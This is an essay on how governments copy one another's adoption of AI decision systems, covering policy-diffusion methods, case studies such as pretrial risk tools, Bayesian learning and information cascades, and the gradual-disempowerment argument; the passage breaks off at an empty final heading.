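# How competitive imitation could spread AI decision-making across governments and consolidate it

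## Policy diffusion, AI in government and gradual disempowerment

Policy diffusion occurs when some governments' policy choices influence the later choices of others. Researchers first studied it systematically among the American states in the first half of the twentieth century. They hypothesized that states act as laboratories, where one state tries a policy and the others adopt it if it works. Later work extended the idea to cities and countries, and to subjects including tax rates, constitutions and election monitoring. Many governments are now adopting artificial intelligence (AI). Diffusion research can help researchers study whether these governments are copying one another, why, and whether the copying will leave them dependent on the same few systems.

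### How policies spread between governments

Occasionally the text of a law shows that it was copied. *Transnational diffusion* (Gilardi, 2012) retells the case of Venezuela, which copied Mexico's tax blacklist so literally that the Venezuelan law cited the Mexican constitution. Venezuela also blacklisted itself, because it was on Mexico's list.

Convergence is easily mistaken for diffusion. Convergence means that policies become more alike, whether or not diffusion is the cause. Two ministries that buy the same chatbot in the same month may have watched each other, or the same vendor may have approached both. Diffusion can also leave policies quite different, depending on whether governments copy a model or only a principle. Gilardi borrows this distinction from Kurt Weyland, who studied Latin American pension reform. A model is a complete design, such as the private pensions that Chile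 introduced in 1981, and governments tend to copy it more or less whole. A principle, such as efficiency in health care, is a loose guideline that each government fits to its own circumstances. "Use AI in public services" is a principle, while one vendor's benefits software is much closer to a model.

Gilardi groups explanations for diffusion under four mechanisms, and bans on smoking in bars and restaurants can illustrate all of them. Learning means using other governments' experience to estimate what a policy will do. Ticino, a Swiss canton on the Italian border, passed Switzerland's first ban after Italy's went through with unexpectedly little trouble. Competition means adopting a policy to gain or keep resources or power that rivals could take. A town council may oppose a restaurant ban while the next town still lets diners smoke, then drop its opposition once that town has a ban.

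Emulation means adopting a policy because it marks a government as proper or modern, whatever its measured effects. A small city may ban smoking because a big city nearby has done so and the council wants the same standing. Coercion means adopting a policy because a more powerful state, a funder or a higher level of government demands or rewards it. An American state can impose a smoking rule on all its cities, or forbid them to pass stricter ones, as the tobacco industry urged states to do. Gilardi doubts that coercion counts as diffusion, since the pressure comes from above rather than from equals, but includes it because much of the literature does.

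Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, looked for all four mechanisms in the antismoking rules of the 675 largest US cities between 1975 and 2000, and found evidence of each. They call emulation "imitation" and distinguish it from learning by whether a government looks at the policy itself or at the government that adopted it. A child who jumps off the garage roof because an older brother did is imitating. In their data, imitation faded sooner than the other mechanisms, and small cities relied on it more than large ones. They also acknowledge that the mechanisms can overlap. A neighbouring city's restaurant smoking ban, for example, offers a lesson and also shifts the local competition for diners.

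Competitive imitation means copying other governments for fear of falling behind them in results or reputation. It falls under the mechanism of competition when the fear is about results, and under emulation when it is about reputation. A government that copies to learn should stop when the results elsewhere turn out badly, but one that copies out of fear has a motive to continue for as long as its rivals do. If every rival reasons the same way, poor results alone may not halt the spread.

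### A scale of delegation

"AI" in government can refer to a spelling assistant or to a program that decides who receives a pension. *We need "semantic" alignment on AI government agents* (Parazzoli and Monge, 2026) cites a review of 91 highly cited papers on the subject, most of which did not specify the system they studied. Here, a government decision system is any software, from a simple scoring tool to an AI agent, that advises a public body on decisions or makes them for it. Delegation is the degree to which officials leave decisions to such a system, and four steps cover most cases.

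On the lowest step, the software gives advice that an official may ignore. Brazil's Alice system scans public purchasing for signs of fraud, error and waste. Its warnings direct auditors to purchases that may need checking, but do not cancel them. Alice analysed nearly 191,000 purchases in 2023, and its warnings led to 203 audits of contracts worth about €4.15 billion, according to *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026), a report by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich democracies.

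One step up, the software sets a default that stands unless an official overrides it. Many American courts use pretrial risk assessment tools, which give judges a statistical score to help them decide whether to release a defendant before trial. Kentucky judges could once consult or ignore such a score. Then a 2011 state law, House Bill 463, required that defendants with low or moderate scores go free without paying bail unless the judge gave a reason to decide otherwise. This change in the law moved the score up the scale without requiring a better program.

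On the third step, the decision is automatic and the citizen can appeal. A camera, a number-plate database and billing software usually issue Dutch speeding fines without any official weighing the case. The car's registered keeper has six weeks to appeal to the public prosecutor, and a person usually judges the case only if the keeper does so. Some governments have special rules for such systems. Canadian federal departments must complete and publish a risk assessment before they deploy one, and French law requires public bodies to disclose and explain algorithm-driven decisions to the people affected.

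The AI agent is at the top. A person sets its goal and limits, and the agent plans the steps and uses other software to carry them out. Ukraine's Diia.AI is a working example. It already issued income certificates on request, and in May 2026 the Ministry of Digital Transformation announced in *Diia.AI on mobile* (2026) that users of the government's phone app could also get residency certificates and pay traffic fines in the chat.

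The scale measures who acts, not how much is at stake. An agent that fetches an income certificate exercises very little power, because there is only one right answer. The Kentucky default, two steps lower, affects whether someone spends the night in jail. Still, small tasks can go wrong, and razomua.media's *Million in a Week* (2026) objects that the Ukrainian ministry publishes neither an error rate for Diia.AI nor a way to appeal its actions.

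### How far governments have gone

In the OECD's survey, 35 of 36 member countries reported that their governments used AI in at least one of four areas of work.

| Area of government work | Countries using AI, 2023 | Countries using AI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Internal processes | 70% | 86% |
| Public services | 67% | 75% |
| Policymaking | 33% | 36% |
| Oversight and accountability | not measured | 33% |

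The 2025 answers describe 2023 and 2024, so they may already be out of date, and neither the United States nor Germany took part. A country also qualifies with a single use, so we can infer almost nothing about delegation from the figure of 35 out of 36. The survey's breakdown of generative AI, the kind that writes text, is more informative. The most common use, in 56% of countries, was helping public servants to draft, search and look things up, while 42% of countries used it for automated reports or summaries to inform decisions. The OECD interprets this as a sign that governments are being cautious and prefer assisting their staff to fully automating decisions.

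Newer counts show that governments are using more AI, but not that they are delegating many more decisions to it. In New Zealand, public bodies reported 545 uses of AI in the 2026 survey published by Digital.govt.nz, up from 272 in the previous survey, although fewer organisations replied. *Over 70% of Public Servants Worldwide Use AI* (Castro, 2026) describes a Google-sponsored survey of 3,335 public servants in ten countries. Over 70% used AI, but only 18% thought their governments were using it effectively. These results mostly describe individuals' use of AI tools.

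Few examples reach the top of the scale. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine eyes AI agents that offer government services to citizens automatically* (2026), Diia.AI had more than 200,000 users by March 2026 but had issued only about 6,000 certificates, so the great majority of its users had so far used it only to ask questions. The United Arab Emirates has the largest plan. In April 2026 its government set a target of moving half of its sectors, services and operations to agentic AI within two years, and promised "autonomous execution and decision-making" (Dubai Media Office, *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*). The country's assistant for citizens and residents, mira, will not begin to roll out until March 2027, and the government aims to have every service on it by the end of that year (Saseendran, 2026, *UAE launches mira, AI assistant for government services;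 available from March 2027*).

Most of the documented use is on the first step, but a handful of governments are preparing to go much higher. It is hard to establish how many systems already serve as defaults or decide automatically, partly because governments keep poor lists. Only three OECD countries (Australia, Canada and Estonia) require agencies to record AI uses in a central repository. Fourteen of the 36 require a risk assessment before deployment, and eleven carry out audits afterwards. In the OECD's *Governing with agentic AI* (2026), a working group of officials from several governments writes that AI agents' capabilities are developing faster than the arrangements for governing them.

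### From adoption to lost influence

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over economies, cultures and states as AI incrementally replaces people. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues contrast it with the sudden takeover described in most accounts of AI risk, because it doesn't require any AI system to seize power. They argue that governments have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, which has kept even autocracies somewhat attentive to what people want. A state that draws its revenue, policing and administration from AI needs people less, and elections could continue while voters lose control of the real decisions. In their account, competition drives the process, because states that keep humans in charge would lose ground to states that do not. Critics have begun to examine the premises of this argument. According to *Why do we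 need social singularity?* (2026), scenarios of this type share an assumption of uninterrupted technical progress.

Competitive imitation could be one route to that outcome. The route has four links:

1. Governments adopt decision systems and delegate real decisions to them.
2. Other governments copy them.
3. The copies come to share suppliers, models or central systems, which is what consolidation means here.
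4. People lose influence over their governments and find it hard to regain.

Each of the four links can hold while the next one fails, so the whole chain is less likely to hold than any single link. For illustration, if each link had a 70% chance of holding once the earlier ones had held, all four would hold about 24% of the time.

A government's AI adoption can fail even when its announcements are impressive. The OECD finds many pilots with little prospect of expanding beyond the pilot stage. A government can also use AI in every office while delegating almost no decisions to it.

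Copying is harder to establish because commercial chatbots became available to ministries everywhere at about the same time, so a wave of adoption would have followed even if no government had looked at another. Half of OECD countries say they base decisions to adopt AI on evidence of potential savings, but only 28% have measured the impact of any use, which suggests that something besides results drives adoption. The OECD asks whether "expectations and pressure" guide adoption more than demonstrated value. That pressure might come from other governments, but it might equally come from finance ministries or vendors. Where governments do copy each other, they can copy restrictions, such as smoking bans, as readily as tools.

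Copying does not automatically lead to consolidation. Governments use Microsoft Copilot and ChatGPT, but they also use their own machines to run open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download, and Spain funds a public family of language models, ALIA. Consolidation can also advance on one measure and stall on another. The Emirates are building FedAI, a single shared platform on which federal bodies develop and run their agents, but for now it has a fair number of suppliers. *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government* (Faisal, 2026) lists Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Google Cloud among the first partners.

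On the last link, a shared system does not reduce anyone's influence as long as elected politicians control it, citizens can appeal against its decisions and the government can replace it. People lose influence when those routes close, or when lock-in sets in, meaning that changing supplier or returning to human work costs more than a government will pay. Kulveit and colleagues' argument does not strictly need the two middle links, since every state could automate for its own reasons, on its own software, and reach the same result. Copying would speed this up and leave fewer governments still using human staff, so there would be fewer examples of how the alternative performs.

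## How researchers test whether governments copy one another

Governments that adopt the same policy at about the same time, or in the same region, may be copying one another. They may also be reacting separately to the same event, such as the arrival of commercial chatbots. *Problems (and solutions) in the measurement of policy diffusion mechanisms* (Maggetti and Gilardi, 2016) compares this to people opening their umbrellas when it starts to rain. Governments may also adopt the same policy because they have similar needs. Two states with overcrowded jails may each decide to score defendants by computer without knowing about the other's decision.

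In 1889 the British statistician Francis Galton commented on a conference paper that compared the marriage and descent laws of many peoples. He asked how far their customs were independent, since some tribes might have taken theirs from a common source and be "duplicate copies of the same original". A researcher who counted ten such tribes as ten cases would have only one independent case. Social scientists call this Galton's problem, and Gilardi notes that most of them long treated it as a nuisance to control for. Diffusion researchers want to measure the copying itself. The same problem applies to the OECD's finding that 35 of 36 member countries use AI in government. If each country decided alone, the finding reflects 35 separate judgments that AI is worth having, but if most of them followed a few leaders, it reflects far fewer.

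Researchers therefore have to show that one government's choice influenced another's, and then work out why. Starke (2013), in *Qualitative Methods for the Study of Policy Diffusion*, calls this the "twin challenge of interdependence". Researchers have done much better at showing influence than at explaining it. Gilardi (2016) writes that research in many areas has shown that diffusion occurs, but that "moving beyond this basic finding has proven difficult".

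### The spatial lag

The main tool for detecting influence is the spatial lag, a weighted average of other governments' earlier policies. For government i in year t, it is

Σⱼ w(ij) × y(j, t−1)

Here y(j, t−1) is 1 if government j had the policy a year earlier and 0 otherwise. The weight w(ij) measures how closely government i is tied to j. In the simplest version, the weights for each government i add up to 1.

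The weights a researcher chooses express a hypothesis about which governments a state watches. Suppose a state borders four others, and a researcher who thinks it watches its neighbours gives each a weight of 0.25. If two of them had the policy last year, the lag is 0.25 + 0.25 + 0 + 0 = 0.5. Now suppose the researcher thinks the state watches its trade rivals instead. Its exports compete mostly with those of one distant state, which gets a weight of 0.8, and slightly with those of one neighbour that has the policy, which gets 0.2. If the distant rival doesn't have the policy, the lag is only 0.2. If the rival adopts it, the lag rises to 1 the following year, even though no neighbour has changed its policy.

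The researcher then puts the lag into a regression alongside domestic conditions such as wealth or party control, and checks whether governments with a higher lag are more likely to have or adopt the policy. Shocks that governments share can still be mistaken for copying. An indicator for each year can control for a shock that hits every government equally, and an indicator for each government can control for its traits that don't change over time. Gilardi says that researchers generally recommend both, but warns that they don't solve every problem. For example, if a chatbot worked much better in English than in other languages, English-speaking governments would adopt it sooner, and a lag weighted by common language would make this look like copying even if none of them had looked at the others.

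### Event history analysis

Event history analysis estimates the chance that a government that has not yet adopted a policy will adopt it in a given period. If 40 states lack a policy at the start of the year and 2 adopt it by December, the average chance for that year, called the hazard, is 2 in 40, or 5%. The researcher then drops the two adopters and calculates the next year's hazard from the remaining 38.

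Frances and William Berry brought this method into diffusion research in 1990 with a study of state lotteries, as Mallinson and Jansa (2025), in *When Is the Right Time to Do a Policy Diffusion Study?*, recount. Earlier researchers had usually examined either a state's internal conditions or the influence of other states. Event history analysis can put both into one equation, often in this form:

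ln(h / (1 − h)) = a + b × spatial lag + c × internal conditions

The hazard is h, and h / (1 − h) is the odds of adopting. The coefficient b is the change in the log of those odds when the lag goes from 0 (no neighbours have the policy) to 1 (all of them do). Berry and Berry found that lotteries in neighbouring states, poor public finances and electoral politics helped to predict which states would start a lottery.

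In a later version of the method, researchers look at pairs of governments and test whether one moved towards the other's policy. They can then include facts about the other government, such as whether its policy worked.

### Economic liberalisation in 182 countries

*The Globalization of Liberalization* (Simmons and Elkins, 2004) was the model for much of the later international research. Simmons and Elkins observed that countries had adopted liberal economic practices in clusters, in time and in space, and suspected diffusion. According to Gilardi's summary, they followed 182 countries as these loosened or tightened their rules on trade payments, capital flows and exchange rates. They then built a series of spatial lags, each with different weights, and controlled for economic and political conditions and for outside political pressure.

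For religion, two countries counted as connected if they had the same dominant faith, so a country's lag was the average policy of the other countries with that faith. For trade competition, the weight was the correlation between two countries' exports to every other country. On this measure, two countries that sell to the same buyers are close competitors even if they are on different continents.

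A country was more likely to change its policy after similar changes by its competitors for capital, by countries with the same religion and by countries with high economic growth. The first result is reasonable evidence of competition, since countries compete for investors, and the third is reasonable evidence of learning, since many liberalisers hoped for growth. The religion result is harder to interpret. Countries with a common faith may emulate one another out of cultural affinity, or they may just hear more about one another's experience and learn from it.

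### Pretrial risk scores in the American states

*The liberal dream of smart detention?* (Wenzelburger and König, 2022) applied these methods to a government decision system, the pretrial risk assessment tool. Developers build such a tool from the records of defendants whom courts previously released. They estimate which facts, such as criminal history, were associated with missing a court date or facing a new charge, and give each fact a weight. A new defendant's score is the sum of the weights that apply.

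The data cover all 50 states from 2000 to the end of 2020, and a statewide tool was in use in 105 of the 1,050 state-years. Virginia was the first state to use one, in 2003. Wenzelburger and König dated each tool by its roll-out because legislation did not reliably show when a tool was in use. Ohio and Utah introduced theirs before legislating, while Iowa piloted a tool called the Public Safety Assessment and then dropped it.

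They had four hypotheses. The first was that states under more fiscal and prison pressure would be more likely to use a tool, since releasing low-risk defendants saves money. The second was that states would be more likely to use a tool if their neighbours already had one. The third was that Democratic governors would favour the tools more than Republican governors, because Republicans were more attached to tough punishment. This was the least obvious hypothesis, since many scholars saw this kind of criminal justice reform as bipartisan. The fourth was that the difference between governors would shrink where Republicans dominated the legislature.

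Wenzelburger and König measured the influence of other states in two ways. One was the share of bordering states that had a tool the year before, which is the spatial lag from the example above. The other was the average distance from a state's centre to the centres of all states that already had a tool.

The results supported all four hypotheses, and the neighbour effect was very large. In the seven models that included the share of neighbours with a tool, its coefficient was between 8.47 and 9.27 and always more than seven times its standard error, when about twice is the usual threshold for significance. If the state with four neighbours has a 5% chance of having a tool when one neighbour has one, a second neighbour getting a tool raises the share by 0.25. With a coefficient of 8.5, this multiplies the odds by e^(8.5 × 0.25), or a little over eight, and raises the chance to about 31%.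 In the three models that used distance instead, states closer to earlier adopters were also more likely to have a tool.

States were also more likely to adopt a tool if they spent heavily on police and prisons, had a large prison population or carried heavy public debt, and less likely if they had a high rate of violent crime. In the model without interactions, having a Democratic governor roughly doubled the odds of adoption, but in further models this held only where Democrats also controlled the legislature. Wenzelburger and König judged the effects of neighbours and fiscal pressure to be much more substantial than those of party.

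The main results, including the neighbour effect, held when the researchers moved the start of the data back to 1995, excluded states such as Nevada that had begun using a tool without a law, or added indicators for the nine census regions. The last check is the most useful because states in the same region often share a penal tradition, which could lead them to similar choices without copying.

Still, we should discount the size of the effect. A standard event history drops a state once it has adopted, but Wenzelburger and König kept adopters in the data and coded every year in which a state had a tool as a 1, partly because some states later gave theirs up. Their models therefore estimate the chance that a state has a tool, not the chance that it adopts one. If two neighbours adopt in 2010 and keep their tools, every later year adds to the apparent link between them. The models include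 a time counter to correct for this, but the coefficient is still not comparable with one from a standard event history. When Mallinson and Jansa re-ran the lottery analysis with data up to 2013, the neighbour coefficient settled at around 3. At that size, a second neighbour would only about double the odds.

Wenzelburger and König also left out indicators for individual states, since these would have removed every state that never used a tool from the analysis. Unmeasured traits that neighbours share could therefore account for part of the effect. So could a common source of advice, such as professional associations or the Justice Reinvestment Initiative, a partnership among states. Wenzelburger and König mention both as channels that their design could not properly test. If one such body recommended tools to several adjoining states, those states would seem to have copied one another even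 if none had. Some states may also have followed their own counties, since several counties were using the tools before any statewide roll-out.

The results support the second link in the route to disempowerment, that governments copy one another, but only for one simple kind of decision system. They don't measure how much governments delegate to these systems, because a score that judges may ignore and a score that sets the default, as in Kentucky, are both coded as 1.

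### What a neighbour effect leaves open

Wenzelburger and König acknowledge that researchers can hardly identify the mechanism from aggregate data. A governor might copy the state next door because its jails emptied without a rise in crime (learning), because its reform made cash bail look backward (emulation), or because both states were seeking the same reform grants (competition). The share of neighbours with a tool would be the same in each case.

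The whole field has this weakness. Maggetti and Gilardi reviewed 114 articles published between 1990 and 2012 and recorded which measurements researchers used as evidence for each mechanism. They left out coercion, which they do not count as diffusion.

| What researchers measured | As a sign of learning | As a sign of emulation | As a sign of competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar position in a network | 6 | 12 | 13 |
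| Geographic proximity | 10 | 11 | 3 |
| Membership of the same organisations | 7 | 14 | 1 |
| Success of the policy | 18 | 3 | 0 |
| Number of earlier adopters | 4 | 7 | 1 |
| Trade flows | 2 | 4 | 5 |

The success of the policy is the only indicator with a fairly settled meaning. Researchers used proximity about equally for learning and emulation, so two of them could find the same neighbour effect and one could attribute it to learning and the other to emulation. When Maggetti and Gilardi compared the articles up to 2008 with later ones, they found that the measurement of learning and competition had become a little more coherent, but that of emulation had not. They advise researchers to measure one mechanism well instead of several badly. A study of learning, for example, needs information on how the policy performed elsewhere.

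A neighbour share cannot show whether governments go on copying after bad results, because it counts a neighbour whose tool failed as much as one whose tool succeeded. This is a serious gap for studying competitive imitation. Evidence about motives usually has to come from other methods. Qualitative researchers use process tracing, in which they reconstruct a decision step by step in search of a "smoking gun", such as the Mexican clauses in Venezuela's tax law.

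The four mechanisms also overlap as concepts, so better measurement alone would not fully separate them. Learning can mean that a minister weighs statistics from abroad, or that a network of experts settles on a shared view of what works, which is hard to distinguish from the spread of a norm. Researchers often use emulation as a catch-all for whatever calculation cannot explain. The competition category covers only rivalry, although governments affected by each other's policies could also agree on a common standard. The categories still help researchers ask what evidence would separate one motive from another, even though a single adoption can have several.

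### Studying a spread before it ends

Most diffusion studies end before the policy has finished spreading. Berry and Berry's lottery data stopped in 1986, when 27 states had lotteries, and by 2013, 44 did. Early and late adopters often have different reasons for adopting a policy, so findings about the first few may not hold for the rest. For example, a 2018 study concluded that medical marijuana laws spread between ideologically similar states, but that pattern disappeared when the same researchers repeated the work on fuller data.

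Mallinson and Jansa tested how common such reversals are. They took 83 policies that at least 42 American states eventually adopted, from identity theft laws to abortion restrictions. For each policy, they estimated the same event history model repeatedly, adding a year of adoptions each time. The neighbour coefficients varied widely until about 20 states had adopted the policy, then mostly levelled off.

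Statistical significance did not settle in the same way. Mallinson and Jansa had expected it to do so as the data grew, but they write that this "proved to be completely wrong". For lotteries, the neighbour effect became significant at the second estimate and stayed significant. For tougher shoplifting penalties, it was significant at the second estimate but not at any later one. For laws protecting victims of sex crimes during trials, it was significant at first, lost significance, and regained it when 48 states had adopted the laws. The neighbour effect was significant at some point for only 22 of the 83 policies.

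The other 61 policies may still have spread through copying, because Mallinson and Jansa used one standard set of predictors for every policy, without the special factors that a dedicated study would include, and because states may copy others that are not next to them. Judging by that last figure, though, neighbour effects are less common than the published record suggests. Journals have been reluctant to print null results, and Mallinson and Jansa suspect that a fair number of the published effects are false positives. Selective publication may also help explain why, as Gilardi observes, researchers almost unanimously find diffusion to be real.

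The same warning applies to the pretrial tools. Their spread was still incomplete when Wenzelburger and König's data ended, and it had partly reversed. Alaska had repealed its tool, and Utah was about to do so.

It applies with more force to AI. Mallinson and Jansa count AI among the policies still in the middle of their spread, and cite recent work on American states' AI legislation and self-driving car policies. That work concerns how states govern the technology, not whether they let it make decisions for them. Researchers studying the second question would have trouble finding a suitable outcome to measure. Almost every government in rich countries now uses AI for something, which leaves too few for a comparison group. AI agents that act on a government's behalf are so rare that a study would have even fewer cases than the 8 to 12 adoptions Mallinson and Jansa have seen in some early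 papers, which they consider too few for general conclusions.

Researchers would probably learn more from something in between, such as the dates on which agencies adopted one kind of system and the authority they gave it. To distinguish learning from the fear of falling behind, they would also need to record what each agency could have known at the time about the system's results elsewhere.

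## Learning from other governments' results

A government that learns from others starts with a rough estimate of how well a policy works, looks at what happened where it was tried, and revises the estimate. If governments did this well, good decision systems would spread and bad ones would be abandoned. This would also strongly protect against competitive imitation, because a tool that failed in one place would lose its appeal in others. How well it works depends on which results governments see and how they interpret them.

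### Updating a belief

Political scientists often model ideal learning with Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence. Suppose a benefits ministry is considering software that flags fraudulent claims and has no strong view of the chance that it will succeed. A Beta(2,2) distribution can represent this belief. It is equivalent to having seen two successes and two failures, so its mean is 2/4, or 0.5.

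The ministry then hears from seven governments that have used the software. Six report success and one reports failure. The ministry adds these to its starting numbers, which gives eight successes and three failures. Its new belief is Beta(8,3), with a mean of 8/11, or about 0.73. The same answer comes from a weighted average of the prior belief (0.5) and the success rate elsewhere (6/7):

(4/11 × 0.5) + (7/11 × 6/7) = 8/11

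Suppose that five more governments had tried the software, failed and kept quiet. The full record would be six successes and six failures, and the ministry's belief should have been Beta(8,8), with a mean of 8/16, or 0.5, the same as before it saw any results. Although the ministry calculated correctly, its biased sample has left it more optimistic than it was at the start and much more confident, with the standard deviation of its belief down from 0.22 to 0.13.

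The damage depends on what a government believed at the start.

| Starting belief | Mean at the start | After the reported results | After the full results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-minded, Beta(2,2) | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Firmly undecided, Beta(20,20) | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Enthusiastic, Beta(8,2) | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.64 |

Unreported failures mislead an open-minded government most. They also deprive an enthusiastic government of evidence that would have lowered its hopes. A ministry could correct for this if it knew how often failures go unreported. In this example, only one failure in six became public, so the ministry could count the reported failure as six. Nobody knows the rate for AI in government, and most OECD countries have not measured the impact of any use, so governments may be unaware of many of their own failures.

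### Information cascades

A government often sees only that others have adopted a tool, not how well it performed. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed that this can lead a whole group to the wrong choice even if every member reasons correctly. In an informational cascade, each newcomer does best to copy earlier decisions, whatever its own information suggests.

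Suppose a tool is equally likely to be good or bad, and governments decide one at a time whether to adopt it. Each government runs a pilot that gives the right answer 60% of the time. Each can also see what earlier governments decided, but not their pilot results. If the evidence is balanced, a government follows its own pilot.

1. The first government follows its pilot.
2. The second can infer the first pilot's result. If its own pilot disagrees, the evidence is balanced and it follows its own. If the two agree, it does the same thing anyway.
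3. If both adopted, the third government knows that two pilots were favourable. Even if its own was unfavourable, the evidence is two to one in favour, so it adopts.
4. The fourth knows that the third would have adopted in any case, and so learns nothing from it. It is in the same position as the third, and it adopts too, as does every government after it.

If the tool is bad, the first two pilots are both wrong with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, and every later government copies the mistake. Both pilots are right with probability 0.36, and then every later government rejects the tool. In the remaining 48% of cases, the first two decisions cancel out and the process starts again with the next two governments. Over a long line of governments, the chance of a mistaken cascade is 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.36), or about 31%. Bikhchandani and colleagues assumed that a government with balanced evidence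 tosses a coin, which raises the chance of a mistaken cascade after two governments from 16% to 28% because the second government sometimes ignores its own correct pilot.

Publishing the pilots would help a great deal, because 101 adoptions in a cascade may contain no more information than the first two. If 101 governments each published a pilot of this quality, the majority result would be wrong only about 2% of the time.

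For the same reason, a cascade is easy to break. Suppose twenty governments have adopted the tool and an auditor publishes one unfavourable evaluation that is no more accurate than a pilot. The next government whose own pilot was unfavourable has two results for the tool and two against, so it follows its own pilot. Bikhchandani and colleagues contrast cascades with other kinds of conformity, in which people face penalties for deviating, gain from doing what others do, or simply like to conform. These become harder to break the longer they last.

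A few bad evaluations should therefore be enough to stop a cascade, though they may not stop competitive imitation. Real governments don't decide one at a time, and a tool that suits one may not suit another. They also see some of each other's results, not just decisions. *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a later review by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, says that observing others can pool information efficiently but can also block learning completely.

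### Evidence that governments learn

Meseguer (2005), in *Rational Learning and Bounded Learning in the Diffusion of Policy Innovations*, tested whether governments behave like the ministry in the first example. Between 1964 and 1990, the 51 developing countries in the study were choosing whether to open up to trade or protect their own industries. For each country and year, Meseguer calculated what a government using Bayes' rule would have believed about growth under each policy, given the results in its own country, its region and the rest of the world. Meseguer also assumed that governments dislike variable results, partly because when a policy's results differ widely from place to place, something else may be causing them.

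Average experience with open trade did not explain why countries adopted it. The share of countries with open trade regimes rose from around 20% in the early 1980s to over 60% by the end of the decade, but their results varied widely. Among the open economies in 1986, South Korea grew by 9.6% while Mexico shrank by 6%. Meseguer then assumed that Latin American governments had learned only from the star performers, Chile and the East Asian countries. This assumption did explain Latin American governments' choices, but it did not help explain those of African governments.

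The Latin American governments probably had good reason to look to East Asia's success, but they could easily have expected too much from opening to trade. Between 1986 and 1990, growth under open trade regimes averaged 0.6% in Latin America, better than the −1.3% under protection but far below East Asia's 6.1%.

Other studies also find that governments learn from each other's results. Gilardi reports that in Meseguer's later work, expected growth influenced several kinds of market reform, though not consistently. Countries were also more likely to sign investment treaties when such treaties seemed to have brought investment to other countries, and to reform health care when similar reforms elsewhere seemed to have cut spending. Researchers are testing what governments believed, so it doesn't matter here whether the apparent benefits were real.

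American states run their own versions of the Children's Health Insurance Program. *States as Policy Laboratories* (Volden, 2006) compared pairs of states from 1998 to 2001 and found that they were more likely to copy a programme that had succeeded, for instance by reducing the share of poor children without insurance. They copied states with similar politics, populations and budgets, rather than simply their neighbours.

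Volden found that success mattered more for changes that lowered costs than for those that raised them, and more for changes made by legislatures than for those made by agencies. Governments often adopt software to save money, so evidence that a decision system saves money might spread readily. But an agency can usually buy software without a new law, so evidence of success may matter less in those decisions.

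Some of this evidence may be weaker than it looks. In a later paper, Volden, Ting and Carpenter argued that existing methods could not show whether governments had learned from each other or experimented separately, according to the notes in adambrown.info's *A formal model of learning and policy diffusion*. A programme that works in Ohio may well work in Michigan, and Michigan's officials might discover this by themselves.

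Governments can also learn about a policy's political consequences. In Gilardi's study of cuts to unemployment benefits, right-wing governments responded more to other governments' election results, and left-wing governments more to the effects of the cuts. A minister could similarly learn that a foreign chatbot launch was popular without learning whether the chatbot gave correct answers.

### Chile's pensions and the use of shortcuts

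In 1981 Chile replaced its public pension system, in which workers' contributions paid for current pensioners, with private accounts. Nine other Latin American countries later implemented versions of the reform, and three more passed laws but stalled in implementing them. For *Bounded Rationality in Latin-American Pension Reform*, Weyland interviewed people involved in the decisions in five countries and concluded that many had relied on mental shortcuts that psychologists have documented in experiments.

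Availability means giving too much weight to vivid or easily accessible information. Bolivia's budget director was looking for a way to contain pension costs and found one in a conference talk by the architect of Chile's reform. The reform teams in Bolivia, Peru and El Salvador had little contact with Argentina and Colombia, which were designing similar reforms at the same time. Unlike Chile in 1981, Argentina and Colombia had to get their reforms through a democratic legislature. Bolivia and El Salvador also overlooked a European design that tied pensions to contributions without the enormous cost of moving to private funds.

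Representativeness means reading too much into a small sample. Chile's private funds earned an average of 13.81% a year from 1981 to 1994, and many reformers took this as proof that private pensions were better. The average then fell to 6.37% from 1994 to 2003. Between 1981 and 2000 the funds returned 11.1% a year, but low earners got only 7.34% after commissions. Chile's savings and growth had risen at about the same time as the reform, so its supporters credited private pensions with both. Later statistical studies were inconclusive, but the promise of growth had already persuaded Peru's president, Alberto Fujimori.

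Anchoring means staying too close to a starting point. Bolivia and El Salvador kept the core of Chile's pension design, although far fewer of their workers had formal jobs and their capital markets were much less developed. Brazil and Costa Rica had experienced pension specialists, who considered more options and moved further from the Chilean model. Weyland found that the countries that copied Chile most faithfully had the least expertise to judge its model.

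Meseguer objects that Weyland generalises from one region and one kind of policy, where a single country was the obvious model. Central bank independence, by contrast, spread to countries as different as Albania, Sweden, Kazakhstan and New Zealand. Early results can also make a good reform look like a failure, since some reforms cause a recession before they do any good. When information is hard to get, a sensible government may look only at nearby or outstanding examples, so rational learning and shortcuts can lead to much the same behaviour.

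I think Meseguer's point explains why Bolivia looked at Chile, but not why Bolivia's reformers expected such high returns to continue. Checking fees and allowing for luck would have taken little effort compared with reforming a pension system. Governments that judge AI mainly by a few celebrated cases could make the same error. A pilot with keen staff and hand-picked tasks is also a small sample, and its results will probably get worse when the whole ministry uses the system.

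### What local governments ask their peers

Small governments seem to want to learn about AI from one another. In *AI Reached Local Governments Before Policy Did*, Silva, Schwanke and Ruff (2026) surveyed 35 people, mostly senior staff in Pennsylvania townships and boroughs with 5,000 to 20,000 residents. Two-thirds used generative AI for work at least monthly, mainly to write, summarise and take notes. Most had no policy on its use. When asked what support would help, respondents said they wanted to see how other governments in their region were using AI and to get basic training for everyday office work. They ranked written guidance and formal reports well below live learning from peers.

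The sample is small and the respondents chose to take part, so we can't generalize from it to all local governments. But the preference is understandable, because half of the respondents named a lack of staff expertise as the biggest barrier to responsible use, and a clerk in a nearby borough can explain what a tool is like in an office of five. The clerk may also admit to failures that would never appear in a report.

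The disadvantage is that neighbours are a small sample, and they may have bought from the same vendor or heard about AI at the same event. They can also describe how they use AI much more easily than they can say how often it is wrong. A borough that has never checked its AI meeting summaries against recordings can only pass on an impression of how accurate they are. Conversations would be more useful if at least one of the governments had measured its results.

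### Whether failure travels

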